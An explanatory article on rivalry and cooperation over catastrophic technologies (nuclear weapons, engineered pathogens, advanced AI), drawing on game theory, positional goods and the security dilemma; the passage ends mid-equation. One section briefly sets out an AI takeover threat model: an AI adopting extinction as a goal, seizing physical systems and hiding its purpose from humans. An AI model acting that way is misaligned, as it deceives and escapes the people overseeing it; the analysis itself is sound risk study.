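# Cooperation and Competition over Technologies That Could Cause Catastrophe

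## What does it mean to compete or cooperate over a dangerous technology?

States, companies and scientists compete to develop new technology, and occasionally they agree to limit that competition. With most inventions, the losers lose money, prestige or a battle, and can try again. A few technologies could do damage so widespread and lasting that it would harm everyone, including whoever developed them first. Nuclear weapons are the established example, and engineered pathogens and very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are much-discussed candidates. Research on how rivals behave over such technologies draws on economics, international relations and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It became more urgent in the 1940s, when physicists who had built the atomic bomb began to argue about who should control it.

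### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Philosophers usually define existential risk more broadly. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included any outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny could therefore qualify even if everyone survived it. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, warns that the idea is still not completely clear, since people can define the loss in terms of potential or expected value and can disagree about which probabilities to use. For discussing rivalry over weapons, it is enough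 to define existential risk roughly as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

Bostrom holds that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, horrible as it would be for the cities involved, because humanity could eventually recover. But a risk can count as existential even if the danger later proves imaginary. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but there was real doubt at the time, so Bostrom lists the test as the first human-made existential risk.

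The collapse of organised society would still fall far short of human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would cause extinction only if some further mechanism killed the survivors. The paper makes this argument about AI, but it also applies to bombs and germs.

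Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of catastrophic risk. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US government by the research institute RAND. The greatest worry beyond the blasts is "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and dims the sun for years, ruining harvests. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) finds that each step in this process adds uncertainty. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US warheads have generally doubted it.

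Whether such a war could end the species is much less certain, and two teams at RAND lean different ways. Willis and colleagues write that severe ecological damage could result in extinction. Michael Vermeer, writing in 2025 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reports that he and two colleagues considered the launch of all 12,000-odd warheads in the world and concluded that some people would most likely survive. (Strictly, both can be right.)

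Engineered pathogens are in the class because they multiply on their own, and because a designer might combine traits such as long latency and high mortality. Vermeer's team judged that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The obstacle to extinction would be reaching everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and isolated communities would shut themselves off. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, calls every line of evidence for such risks "equivocal". In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI language models reached certain abilities, but an epidemic is far less severe than extinction. Estimates for the whole century have even weaker support.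 *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* traces one estimate, of about a 1% chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100, to twelve graduate students.

The case for including advanced AI rests on what future systems might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review produced with the help of more than 100 experts, describes "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others reply that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that no scenario could make AI conclusively an extinction threat, but concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible. An AI would need to adopt extinction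 as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, win human help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without people to maintain it. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood of AI catastrophe and little rigorous modelling. But in a statement from the United Nations (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs its scientific panel on AI, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

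Nuclear weapons look unlikely to cause extinction. We can be much less confident about engineered pathogens and AI, where extinction is harder to rule out. None of the three clearly fits what Bostrom elsewhere calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Civilization has survived alongside nuclear weapons since 1945. What happens depends heavily on what their owners do, so the form of the rivalry matters. This dependence is also one reason that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80% in a survey by Willis and colleagues.

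### Three things people call competition

Two bakeries on the same street compete for customers. Each gains by offering something buyers prefer, under a government that enforces contracts and punishes arson. If one goes bankrupt, its baker finds other work. Makers of dangerous technology can compete in this ordinary way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

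In a rivalry for rank, by contrast, the prize is being ahead of others. An Olympic final has one gold medal, however fast everyone runs. Economists call something a positional good if its value to its owner depends mainly on having more or better of it than others. National prestige works in much the same way. The United States wanted to be the first to land people on the Moon, and landing second would have taken the same engineering but earned far less prestige.

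States also compete for security, and they do so under anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority above states can enforce agreements. A government whose rival secretly breaks a treaty has no court or police to turn to, so it has reason to prepare for what the rival could do as well as for what the rival promises. In *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish argues that fear of what rivals could do has driven the most reckless projects on record. Physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get it first, and then built the hydrogen bomb out of fear of another rival state. Soviet leaders justified a huge biological weapons programme by the possibility that the Americans had one too, although as far as Ladish can tell, the Americans had nothing on that scale.

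Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, a study for charitable donors, describes three ways that rivalry between great powers can lead to catastrophe. It can make war more likely, make accidents more likely, and spread dangerous technology to more hands. Founders Pledge expects the overall effect to be large and harmful, but it is very uncertain about the size of the individual effects and, for some of them, about whether they make the world more dangerous or safer.

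A single project can involve all three kinds. The big rockets of the 1950s and 1960s earned money for contractors and prestige for governments, and some of the same designs carried nuclear warheads. But the remedies differ. A regulator can stop bakeries from cutting corners by holding them all to the same hygiene rule, so that none is at a disadvantage. Rival states have no regulator, so they have to make any rules themselves, through promises and their own means of checking that those promises are kept.

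### When what suits each does not suit all

A few ideas from economics and game theory explain how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. When someone burns garden waste, for example, the smoke gets into the neighbours' washing. Because the people who light bonfires don't bear this harm, they light more of them than the street as a whole would choose. Harms from commercial AI can follow the same pattern. When someone uses an AI product to make fake intimate images, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the product maker's accounts. Nuclear winter would be an externality on a global scale. The National Academies note that research in the 1980s implied it would affect virtually every country, including those that took no part in the war.

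A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. For example, everyone who walks home at night wants the street lamps lit, but would rather somebody else paid for them. Safety from global catastrophe has both properties. A country that gives up a risky weapons programme makes the whole sacrifice itself, while the benefit is spread over eight billion people, most of them in other countries. Countries left to themselves will therefore tend to supply too little of this safety, even if they all want it.

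In a zero-sum contest, such as two friends playing poker for cash, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A positive-sum exchange leaves both sides better off, as when a gardener with too many tomatoes swaps some for a neighbour's eggs. Rivalry over dangerous technology usually mixes the two. Two states may be in a zero-sum contest over which of them leads and still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, which gives them something to bargain over even if they are bitter enemies.

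An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. When the front row at a concert stands, the rows behind stand too, until everyone is standing. Nobody sees any better than when everyone sat, and everyone's legs hurt, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs, so standing is a poor equilibrium. Everyone sitting might also be an equilibrium, as in the game theorists' stag hunt, or the front row might be tempted to stand again for a better view, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The prospects for restraint between rivals depend a good deal on which game better describes their situation.

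### Degrees of cooperation

States can cooperate without being friends or even signing an agreement. Cooperation comes in steps, and states have tried or at least proposed each one.

| Step | What the rivals do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit restraint | Hold back without an agreement, each expecting the other to do the same | No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though no treaty among the nuclear-armed states forbids it |
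| Hotline | Keep a direct line open for emergencies | Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Shared safety knowledge | Tell each other how to prevent accidents | Nuclear plant operators from East and West founded a world association in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster |
| Limits on numbers | Keep the technology but cap how much of it each side has | In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads each |
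| Ban with inspection | Give the technology up and let outsiders check | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention admit international inspectors |
| Joint ownership | Run the technology together | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium through a joint venture, Urenco |
| World authority | Hand control to a body above all of them | In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused |

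Each step down the table requires both sides to reveal more and give up more freedom of action. A hotline costs almost nothing and requires neither government to trust the other. A ban with inspection requires governments to let foreigners into places they would prefer to keep closed. Only a world authority would end anarchy, at least for the technology in question. The physicist Niels Bohr had something on that scale in mind in 1946 when he called for "the abolition of barriers hitherto considered necessary to safeguard national interests", in a passage that Ladish quotes. Hostile powers have not gone that far with nuclear weapons, and the owners of Urenco were already allies when they began.

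The order is only rough. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, requires more than a cap on warheads because it bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors, so its members are less able to tell whether the others comply.

Rivals also do not have to choose one step for the whole relationship. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in the middle of an arms race, and the Soviet arsenal went on growing until the 1980s. Throughout that time, they also backed opposing sides in other countries' wars and spied on each other. Asking whether two powers cooperate is therefore too coarse unless the question specifies the issue and the step.

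There is seldom much reason to go far along this scale for ordinary technology, but destructive power may change that. Ross explains that some climate scientists believe a state could launch a perfectly successful nuclear first strike and still endanger its own survival through the cooling that followed, which they call "self-assured destruction". Yet cooperation has dangers too. A state that holds back while its rival cheats may lose what it was arming to protect, and an authority strong enough to stop all cheating would be hard to resist if it turned bad. When does a technology's destructive power change which arrangement is best?

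## Why does competition suit ordinary goods but perhaps not weapons of mass destruction?

Suppose that a loaf of bread costs $2 to make, including the baker's wages, and that the only bakery in town sells it for $4. A second baker opens across the street and charges $3.50, and customers switch. The first baker drops to $3. The price keeps falling towards $2, below which either baker would lose money. After that, a baker can win customers only by baking better bread or by finding a cheaper way to make it. Whoever does so earns more for a few months, until the other copies the improvement. Both bakers earn less than a lone baker would, but everyone who eats bread is better off, even if neither baker cares about the town.

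The two bakers would rather quietly agree to keep the price at $4. That would also be cooperation, but competition law in most countries bans it. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay about governments racing to build AI, Brian Tomasik (2013) observes that business competition leaves companies worse off and consumers better off, and that it persists partly because antitrust laws protect it. He compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both prisoners would do better if they kept quiet, but the police want them to confess.

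When rivals fail to cooperate, everyone else can benefit, depending on how the rivalry affects them and how much the loser stands to lose.

### What market rivalry relies on

When one bakery drives another out of business, the losing owner loses a shop and some savings. Bankruptcy law limits the damage, and most of it falls on the owner, who took the gamble, though the staff and the bank suffer too. *Wilkinson on Side Effects*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a similar case, in which a new hot dog stand takes some business from the one across the street. The law gives the first owner no right to compensation, which Wilkinson thinks is right. Economists call this kind of harm a pecuniary externality. It reaches the rival only through the market, and the customer or the newcomer gains what the rival loses. Bonfire smoke is different because nobody gains the clean air that the neighbours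 lose.

Bankruptcy limits what a failed business can lose, but nothing similar limits a country's losses in a nuclear war, and even the winner may suffer badly. If the scientists who expect such a war to cause severe cooling are right, the winner's own harvests could fail. A contagious germ used as a weapon could also spread back to the country that made it.

Limits on losses can even make companies less careful. A company with $10 million in assets whose escaped pathogen did $10 billion of damage could pay for at most a thousandth of it. Its owners have a financial reason to consider only that thousandth when they decide how much to spend on safety. The argument for competition can therefore fail for a dangerous enough product, even if no army ever uses it.

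Market rivalry also works by trial and error. Nobody knows in advance which new products people will want, so firms try many, and buyers ignore the failures. People can learn even from lethal mistakes. If a car's bad brakes kill people, the maker can recall the other cars and engineers can work out what went wrong, so the next car is safer. But someone has to survive a mistake to learn from it, and nobody would survive extinction. Some lesser disasters are just as hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread through a population, or make a published recipe for one secret again.

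Competition between firms usually benefits the public, since most people are customers. The public may also gain quite a lot from competition in nuclear weapons, if fear of retaliation has prevented large wars, or it may gain very little. A nuclear power's arsenal may protect its allies, but people in countries without such an ally share the danger without having any say in the matter. Biotechnology and AI are harder to judge than warheads because competition in those fields brings the public cheaper medicines and better software almost every day, while any catastrophic harm might come all at once.

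The law also forbids bakers from burning down each other's shops. Without that law, arson might be the cheapest way to beat a rival, and bakers would spend on guards what they now spend on ovens. Under anarchy, nobody enforces such a law, and the power to harm a rival is what a buyer of weapons pays for.

That is true of every weapon, down to the rifle. But the harm from nuclear weapons and contagious pathogens could also reach neutral countries and the weapon's owner, and might be permanent. Switzerland stayed neutral in both world wars, but neutrality would not protect it from a nuclear winter. Governments usually class chemical weapons as "weapons of mass destruction" too, but they are closer to the rifle in this respect because their effects, though horrible, are local.

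These conditions are matters of degree, and ordinary goods can fail them too. Oil companies sold leaded petrol in competitive markets for decades while it poisoned children. Governments eventually banned it, and because the ban applied to every company, none lost its place in the market by complying. Competition over fairly dangerous goods can work well if somebody has the power to correct such failures.

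### When rank is the prize

Competition isn't always healthy even when nobody is in danger, because competing for rank can waste a great deal. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply, at least for some years, can't be increased much, if at all, without a loss of quality. Examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes, suburban land and top jobs in organisations. Economic growth can't provide these goods to everyone the way it can provide washing machines.

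Hirsch described three things that can happen when more people want such a good. They may crowd in and spoil it, as when developers build a new suburb around an old one and cut it off from the countryside. They may bid up the price, so that the richest get it. Or they may have to do more to qualify for it, as when ever more people apply for three good jobs and collect more degrees to compete. Hirsch called this a zero-sum game, which Tyssedal considers only roughly right, because supply can sometimes increase a little. The contest for jobs is also worse than zero-sum, because the applicants spend extra years studying for the same three jobs.

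Robert Frank, whose version of the idea most economists now use, defines positional goods by how much their value depends on comparison with what others have, instead of by limited supply. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people pick the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday a year where others get six and two weeks where others get one, he reports that most take the four weeks. Houses are therefore positional, and holidays much less so. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, describes a similar choice between earning $110,000 where others earn $200,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $85,000. The higher salary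 would buy 10% more of everything, yet a substantial proportion of people say they would take the lower one.

People's answers about imaginary worlds are weak evidence of how they actually behave. Frank and two colleagues also looked at house prices in 181 American school districts in 2000. They measured inequality as the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's. For each one-unit rise in that ratio, the median house cost about $38,000 more, after allowing for median income and a few other factors. Frank explains this as an "expenditure cascade", in which the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them follow, and so on. But this is a correlation, and Hirsch's kind of scarcity could account for some of it. Rich families bidding for limited land near good schools would raise prices for everyone, even if nobody cared whose house was bigger.

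Frank doesn't think envy is the main cause either. Parents who want an average school for their children may have to buy an average house in the district, however large that has become. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits for interviews. One candidate's new suit makes the others look worse, so they buy new suits too, and everyone has spent more but has the same chance of the job as before.

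Frank regards this as literally the same problem as a military arms race. Two countries each divide their resources between weapons and everything else. Having lower living standards than its rival would be uncomfortable for a country, but having weaker forces could make it lose its independence, so relative standing matters more for weapons. When one side shifts money into weapons, the other follows, and both end up no safer and somewhat poorer. Frank argues that if relative standing mattered just as much for living standards, there would be no arms race, because the pain of falling behind in everything else would exactly offset the attraction of getting ahead in weapons.

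With cars, the resemblance to an arms race extends to physical danger. When Frank lectured in 2004, a new Honda Civic weighed 2,500 pounds and shared the road with Ford Excursions that weighed 7,500. According to Frank, the odds of dying in a collision are roughly five times higher if the other vehicle is that heavy. A family with no wish to show off might buy a heavy car because other people have them, and that car then endangers the next family.

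Weapons fit Frank's definition better than Hirsch's. Factories can always make more missiles, so the supply isn't fixed, but a missile's value to its owner depends on what the other side has. Being the leading power is also positional in Hirsch's sense, since only one state can hold that position. Nuclear weapons fit Frank's definition less well than tanks do, because a state that could destroy any attacker with 200 surviving warheads may not need to care much whether its rival has 300 or 3,000. That would leave room for restraint, though the superpowers kept building long after they had passed any such number.

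If everyone would be better off spending less, they have a reason to agree on a limit. Frank calls such limits "positional arms control agreements" (*Social norms as positional arms control agreements*, 2012). A school uniform is one example, because it saves parents from having to match each other's spending on clothes. Strangers applying for the same job can hardly negotiate a limit on suits, so Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax, modelled on pollution charges, which leaves people free to compete but makes competing more expensive. But two governments can negotiate, and if they cut their forces in step, they keep the same balance for less money.

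In Frank's theory, people spend too much on positional goods, which they judge by comparison with what others have, and too little on other goods. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), an outline of Frank's 2008 paper, lists safety at work among the things that people seem to judge mainly in absolute terms. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post, cites a Swedish survey in which income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not. Its writer had earlier complained that Frank offered no evidence of such differences. If governments have similar priorities, which is far from certain, rivals who compete for rank will tend to skimp on safety, even though they value it.

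Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, agree with Frank that positional goods are scarce, but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that he overstates the case for government action. In their view, his argument depends on several shaky assumptions: that people's happiness can be compared across time, that markets in which the winner takes nearly everything are widespread, that voluntary customs fail to deal with the problem, and that leisure and government programmes are much less positional than the things he wants to tax. They add that governments have failings of their own, and that whoever proposes coercion has the burden of proof.

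Kashdan and Klein also worry that a luxury tax would slow innovation. According to *On Positional Consumption and Technological Innovation* (Bernardino and Araújo, 2010), they follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that rich people who buy expensive novelties pay for experiments that later benefit everyone. In *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, Frank (2006) replied that the tax would move spending from consumption to investment without reducing the total, and that investment drives innovation too. Bernardino and Araújo think a lot depends on what people are competing over. Buyers who want the car that drives best give engineers something to work on, while rivalry over a car's badge keeps the badge expensive without leading to any invention. The two also doubt anyone could measure the overall effect in practice.

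The objection about happiness surveys doesn't apply to weapons, because the harm of being outgunned doesn't depend on them. Frank's preferred remedy, a tax, wouldn't work either, because no world government exists to collect it. Kashdan and Klein's distrust of public authority applies rather well, since a body strong enough to limit everyone's arsenals would have interests of its own.

Faster innovation is an argument against competition when the innovation is what people fear. Tomasik accepts that arms races generally speed up innovation and says that this can be good if the product is "both salutary and not risky". He thinks general AI fails this test, partly because racers skimp on safety to improve their chances, a tendency that researchers have studied with formal models. A race to develop a vaccine can pass if regulators insist on trials. A race to build nuclear reactors might bring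 cheap electricity sooner, but also accidents. Tomasik adds that rivals who keep secrets share fewer discoveries about safety, but also fewer about how to build the technology, which slows the race. He is unsure which effect is larger.

### A contest for a prize of 100

A small example shows how the pieces fit together. Two rivals split a prize of 100 in proportion to their efforts, and each unit of effort costs 1. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. If one rival spends x and the other spends y, the first ends up with

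100x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of effort brings that rival an extra 100y/(x + y)² of the prize (the derivative of the first term). Spending more is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the cost of 1. Because the rivals are identical, we can look for an equilibrium in which x = y. The gain is then 100x/4x², or 25/x, which equals 1 when x = 25. Each rival spends 25 and receives half the prize, or 50, for a net gain of 25.

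If they had split the prize without spending anything, each would have kept 50. The contest uses up half the prize and leaves their shares unchanged. This is the same kind of waste as in Frank's interview suit example, and it occurs even though the contest so far poses no danger to anyone.

Now make the effort dangerous. Each unit of total effort adds 0.001 to the chance of a disaster that would cost each rival 1,000. The expected damage to each is 0.001 × 1,000 × (x + y), which is just x + y, so the first rival ends up with

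100x/(x + y) − x − (x + y)

An extra unit of effort now takes 2 from the rival making it, 1 for the effort itself and 1 in added expected damage. It also adds 1 to the other side's expected damage, but the rival making the effort doesn't take that into account. Each rival therefore adds effort until the gain from another unit, 25/x, falls to 2, which happens at x = 12.5. Total effort is then 25, the chance of disaster is 2.5%, and each rival's expected damage is 25. After subtracting 12.5 for effort and 25 for damage from a half-share of 50, each is left with 12.5. Mutual restraint would still have left each with 50.

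The prospect of a worse disaster makes the rivals spend less effort, but it doesn't leave them better off. Write each rival's loss from the disaster as 1,000 × d. An extra unit of effort then costs 1 + d, so each spends 25/(1 + d). Each keeps 50 − x − 2dx, where x is the effort each spends. In equilibrium 50 equals 2(1 + d)x, so this comes to x. Each rival therefore also keeps 25/(1 + d), which falls as d rises.

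| Cost of the disaster to each rival | Effort by each | Chance of disaster | Expected damage to each | What each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster possible | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 2.5% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 3,000 | 6.25 | 1.25% | 37.5 | 6.25 |
| 9,000 | 2.5 | 0.5% | 45 | 2.5 |

From the second row to the last, the disaster becomes nine times as damaging but only a fifth as likely, so the expected damage nearly doubles. The gain from agreeing on restraint also grows, from 25 each in the harmless contest to 47.5 each in the last row.

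Restraint is still hard to reach because it isn't an equilibrium. If the disaster would cost 1,000 and one rival spends nothing, the other can spend a single unit and take the whole prize, for a net 98 instead of 50. Quitting alone is no solution either. If the other side kept spending 12.5, the side that quit would get none of the prize and still face an expected loss of 12.5 from the disaster, whereas quitting the harmless contest would bring no loss.

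Bystanders do worse. If eight other countries would also lose 1,000 each in the disaster but cannot win the prize, the rivals have no selfish reason to change anything, so they still spend 12.5 each. Together, the eight countries lose an expected 200, twice the value of the prize.

But the bystanders could equally be the reason to want a race. Suppose each unit of effort in the harmless contest produced something worth 3 to the public, as better bread might. The rivals would spend 50 between them and still keep 25 each, while the public would gain 150, for a total of 200. If they had agreed not to compete, they would have kept 100 and the public would have got nothing. The rivals behave the same way in both versions, and only the sign of the effect on everyone else differs, which is Tomasik's point about salutary products.

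These conclusions depend on the assumption that a tiny effort is almost perfectly safe, which makes cheating on restraint always tempting. If even the smallest attempt carried more than a 5% chance of the disaster, a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would be more than 50, the most a cheat could gain by seizing the other half of the prize. Each rival would then hold back for its own sake as long as the other did. How hard it is to cooperate over real technologies therefore depends heavily on whether any attempt at all carries a serious danger.

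The risk rivals take also depends on how large they believe the prize is. If both believed it was worth 1,000 instead of 100, each would spend 125 and the chance of disaster would be 25%. If the prize turned out to be worth only 100, each would have lost 325 in expectation to win half of it. Governments that believe coming second means being conquered will take risks that look insane to anyone who doubts it.

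### Who gains from preventing extinction?

Each rival in the contest counted the whole of its own loss, but a country deciding whether to pay for the world's safety would receive only part of the benefit. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) both treat protection from existential risk as a global public good that also benefits future generations. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, did the same and expected individual nations to invest too little in it.

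Suppose a state has 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States, and could spend $10 billion on a safety programme that would spare the people now alive an expected loss of $100 billion. The benefit to the world is ten times the cost. But if the loss is spread evenly, only $4 billion of the benefit goes to the state's own citizens, so a government that counts only them will turn the programme down. If all countries paid in proportion to population, the same state would pay $400 million for its $4 billion of benefit and should readily agree. Each country would still do better if the others paid and it did not, which is the free-rider problem common to public goods such as street lighting.

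Counting future people makes the state's share of the stakes even smaller. If humanity would otherwise last for ten more generations of the same size, people alive today are one-eleventh of everyone with something at stake, and the state's 4% of them is about 0.4% of the total. Later generations can't vote, sign treaties or pay for their own protection in advance. A government can borrow and leave part of the debt to its own future taxpayers, but it can't charge other countries' future taxpayers. Some philosophers would object to this calculation because they deny that people who are never born have lost anything. On that view the state's share is still 4%, which was already too little for it to act alone.

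The figure is a share of the world's loss, though, and for the state in question that share would be all of its citizens. A government that believed in a 10% chance of extinction next year would have reason to spend heavily on preventing it even if it cared nothing for foreigners. Governments neglect these risks because each gets only a small share of the benefit of prevention and the chance of catastrophe in any one year is also small. The Future of Humanity Institute points out that such risks are improbable in any one year but accumulate. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century but only about 0.4% over a four-year term of office, which makes it easy for a government to leave the risk to its successor.

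The same arithmetic makes states too willing to create risks. Suppose a weapons programme would give the state an advantage worth $10 billion and impose an expected loss of $100 billion on the world. If the state's own people bear $4 billion of that loss, the state appears to gain $6 billion overall. But if the advantage lies only in outranking a rival, the rival loses about $10 billion, and the world takes on the danger for no net benefit. Survival is hardly a positional good, since one person's survival is worth no less when others survive too, except to the bitterest of enemies.

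## Are the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma?

Two states are each deciding whether to build a new weapon or hold back. Game theorists use a letter for a state's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes. T, for temptation, is the payoff for building alone. R, for reward, is each state's payoff if both hold back. P, for punishment, is each state's payoff if both build. S, for sucker, is the payoff for holding back while the rival builds. Game theorists call the choice to build "defecting", even if neither state promised to hold back.

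*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses simple numbers to describe a nuclear arms race. Building the bomb costs 1, and a state that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. If the rival holds back, building brings 1 (T) instead of 0 (R). If the rival builds, building brings −1 (P) instead of −2 (S). This race is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by building in either case, but both then end up with −1 instead of the 0 they would get if neither built.

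In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays put, but a hunter who suspects that another is about to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. R is now the highest payoff, so a player has reason to defect only out of fear that the other will. The post's example is a nuclear first strike that would weaken the enemy's retaliation without preventing it. Each side gets 0 from peace, −2 from striking alone, −4 if both strike, and −5 if only the other side strikes. Each side therefore does best by keeping the peace unless it thinks the other is likely to strike.

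In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, but crashing is worse than losing face, so P is the lowest payoff.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best choice | Weapons example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other does | Building a first nuclear arsenal |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Do what the other does | Launching a nuclear first strike |
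| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the other | Standing firm in the Cuban missile crisis |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect, and refuse any deal | Two powers that both want a missile more than a ban on it |
| Harmony | R > T, and S at least equal to P | Hold back, whatever the other does | A bomb certain to kill its owner too |

In deadlock, the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. The United States and Russia may have come close to it in 2019, when the United States left the 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range land-based missiles. American officials accused Russia of cheating, but Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, thinks the United States left mainly because of China, which was building up missiles that the treaty kept the United States from matching in Asia. In harmony, the two sides don't need to negotiate. If an atomic bomb had been certain to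 ignite the atmosphere, as some people feared early on, no sane government would have wanted to test one, whatever its enemies were doing.

When two states are in conflict, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) recommends checking first for deadlock, where no deal would suit both sides, because that is the likelier explanation. People who write about arms races tend to start instead with the prisoner's dilemma, which assumes that such a deal exists and the states missed it.

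### How fear can start an arms race

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants anything that belongs to another. John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live under anarchy fear attack, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst too. Herz thought the dilemma was as old as human society and that the atomic stand-off of his day was its extreme form.

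*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw it as a weapon against them, since a Germany that controlled the sea could land its army in England. According to Jervis, they were right, but they often overlooked the threat their own ships posed to Germany.

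In Jervis's view, two things determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. If defence is stronger, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the race gradually ends. If attack is stronger, each side has to match the other, and in a crisis each has a reason to strike first. The second is whether weapons for attack can be told apart from weapons for defence. Tanks can be used for both, but forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only forts shows that it has no plans to invade.

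The worst case is when attack is stronger than defence and the weapons for each look alike. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because its generals wrongly expected a quick war that whoever struck first would win. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and he argues that if governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of across the border. Most of history has been milder, with weapons that look alike but defence stronger than attack. If attack is stronger but the weapons look different, peaceful states can at least recognise each other and get some warning of aggression. The safest case is when defence is stronger and the weapons look different, and governments could have had something like this before 1914 if they had understood their weapons.

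Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual distinction between offense and defense. States cannot shield their cities from a large missile attack, so they protect themselves by being able to retaliate. This makes a weapon that threatens cities defensive and a system that shields them offensive, because the system's owner could strike without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore preferred missiles on submarines to missiles on land. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to watch how many the other has. Submarine missiles are little use against submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other's.

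These conditions affect the payoffs. A state that can survive being cheated has a less terrible S, and can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's lead was large enough to withstand a Soviet head start, while supporters thought a Soviet head start would almost guarantee catastrophe. A few American analysts in the late 1950s argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a state that doesn't expect to be disarmed has less reason to shoot first.

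### When a disaster would hit both sides

The security dilemma concerns the harm that one state can do to another. A technology that could escape its maker's control could also harm both states, whichever one makes it. The August 2026 post analyzes how this shared danger changes the game when the technology is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

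Let winning the race safely be worth W, and let losing it to a rival who keeps control cost W. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them |D|. This happens with probability p. If nobody builds, nothing changes, so R is 0. A state that builds alone is sure to finish first, and gets

T = (1 − p)W − p|D|

If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the hope of gaining W and the fear of losing it cancel out. Only the risk of disaster is left:

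P = −p|D|

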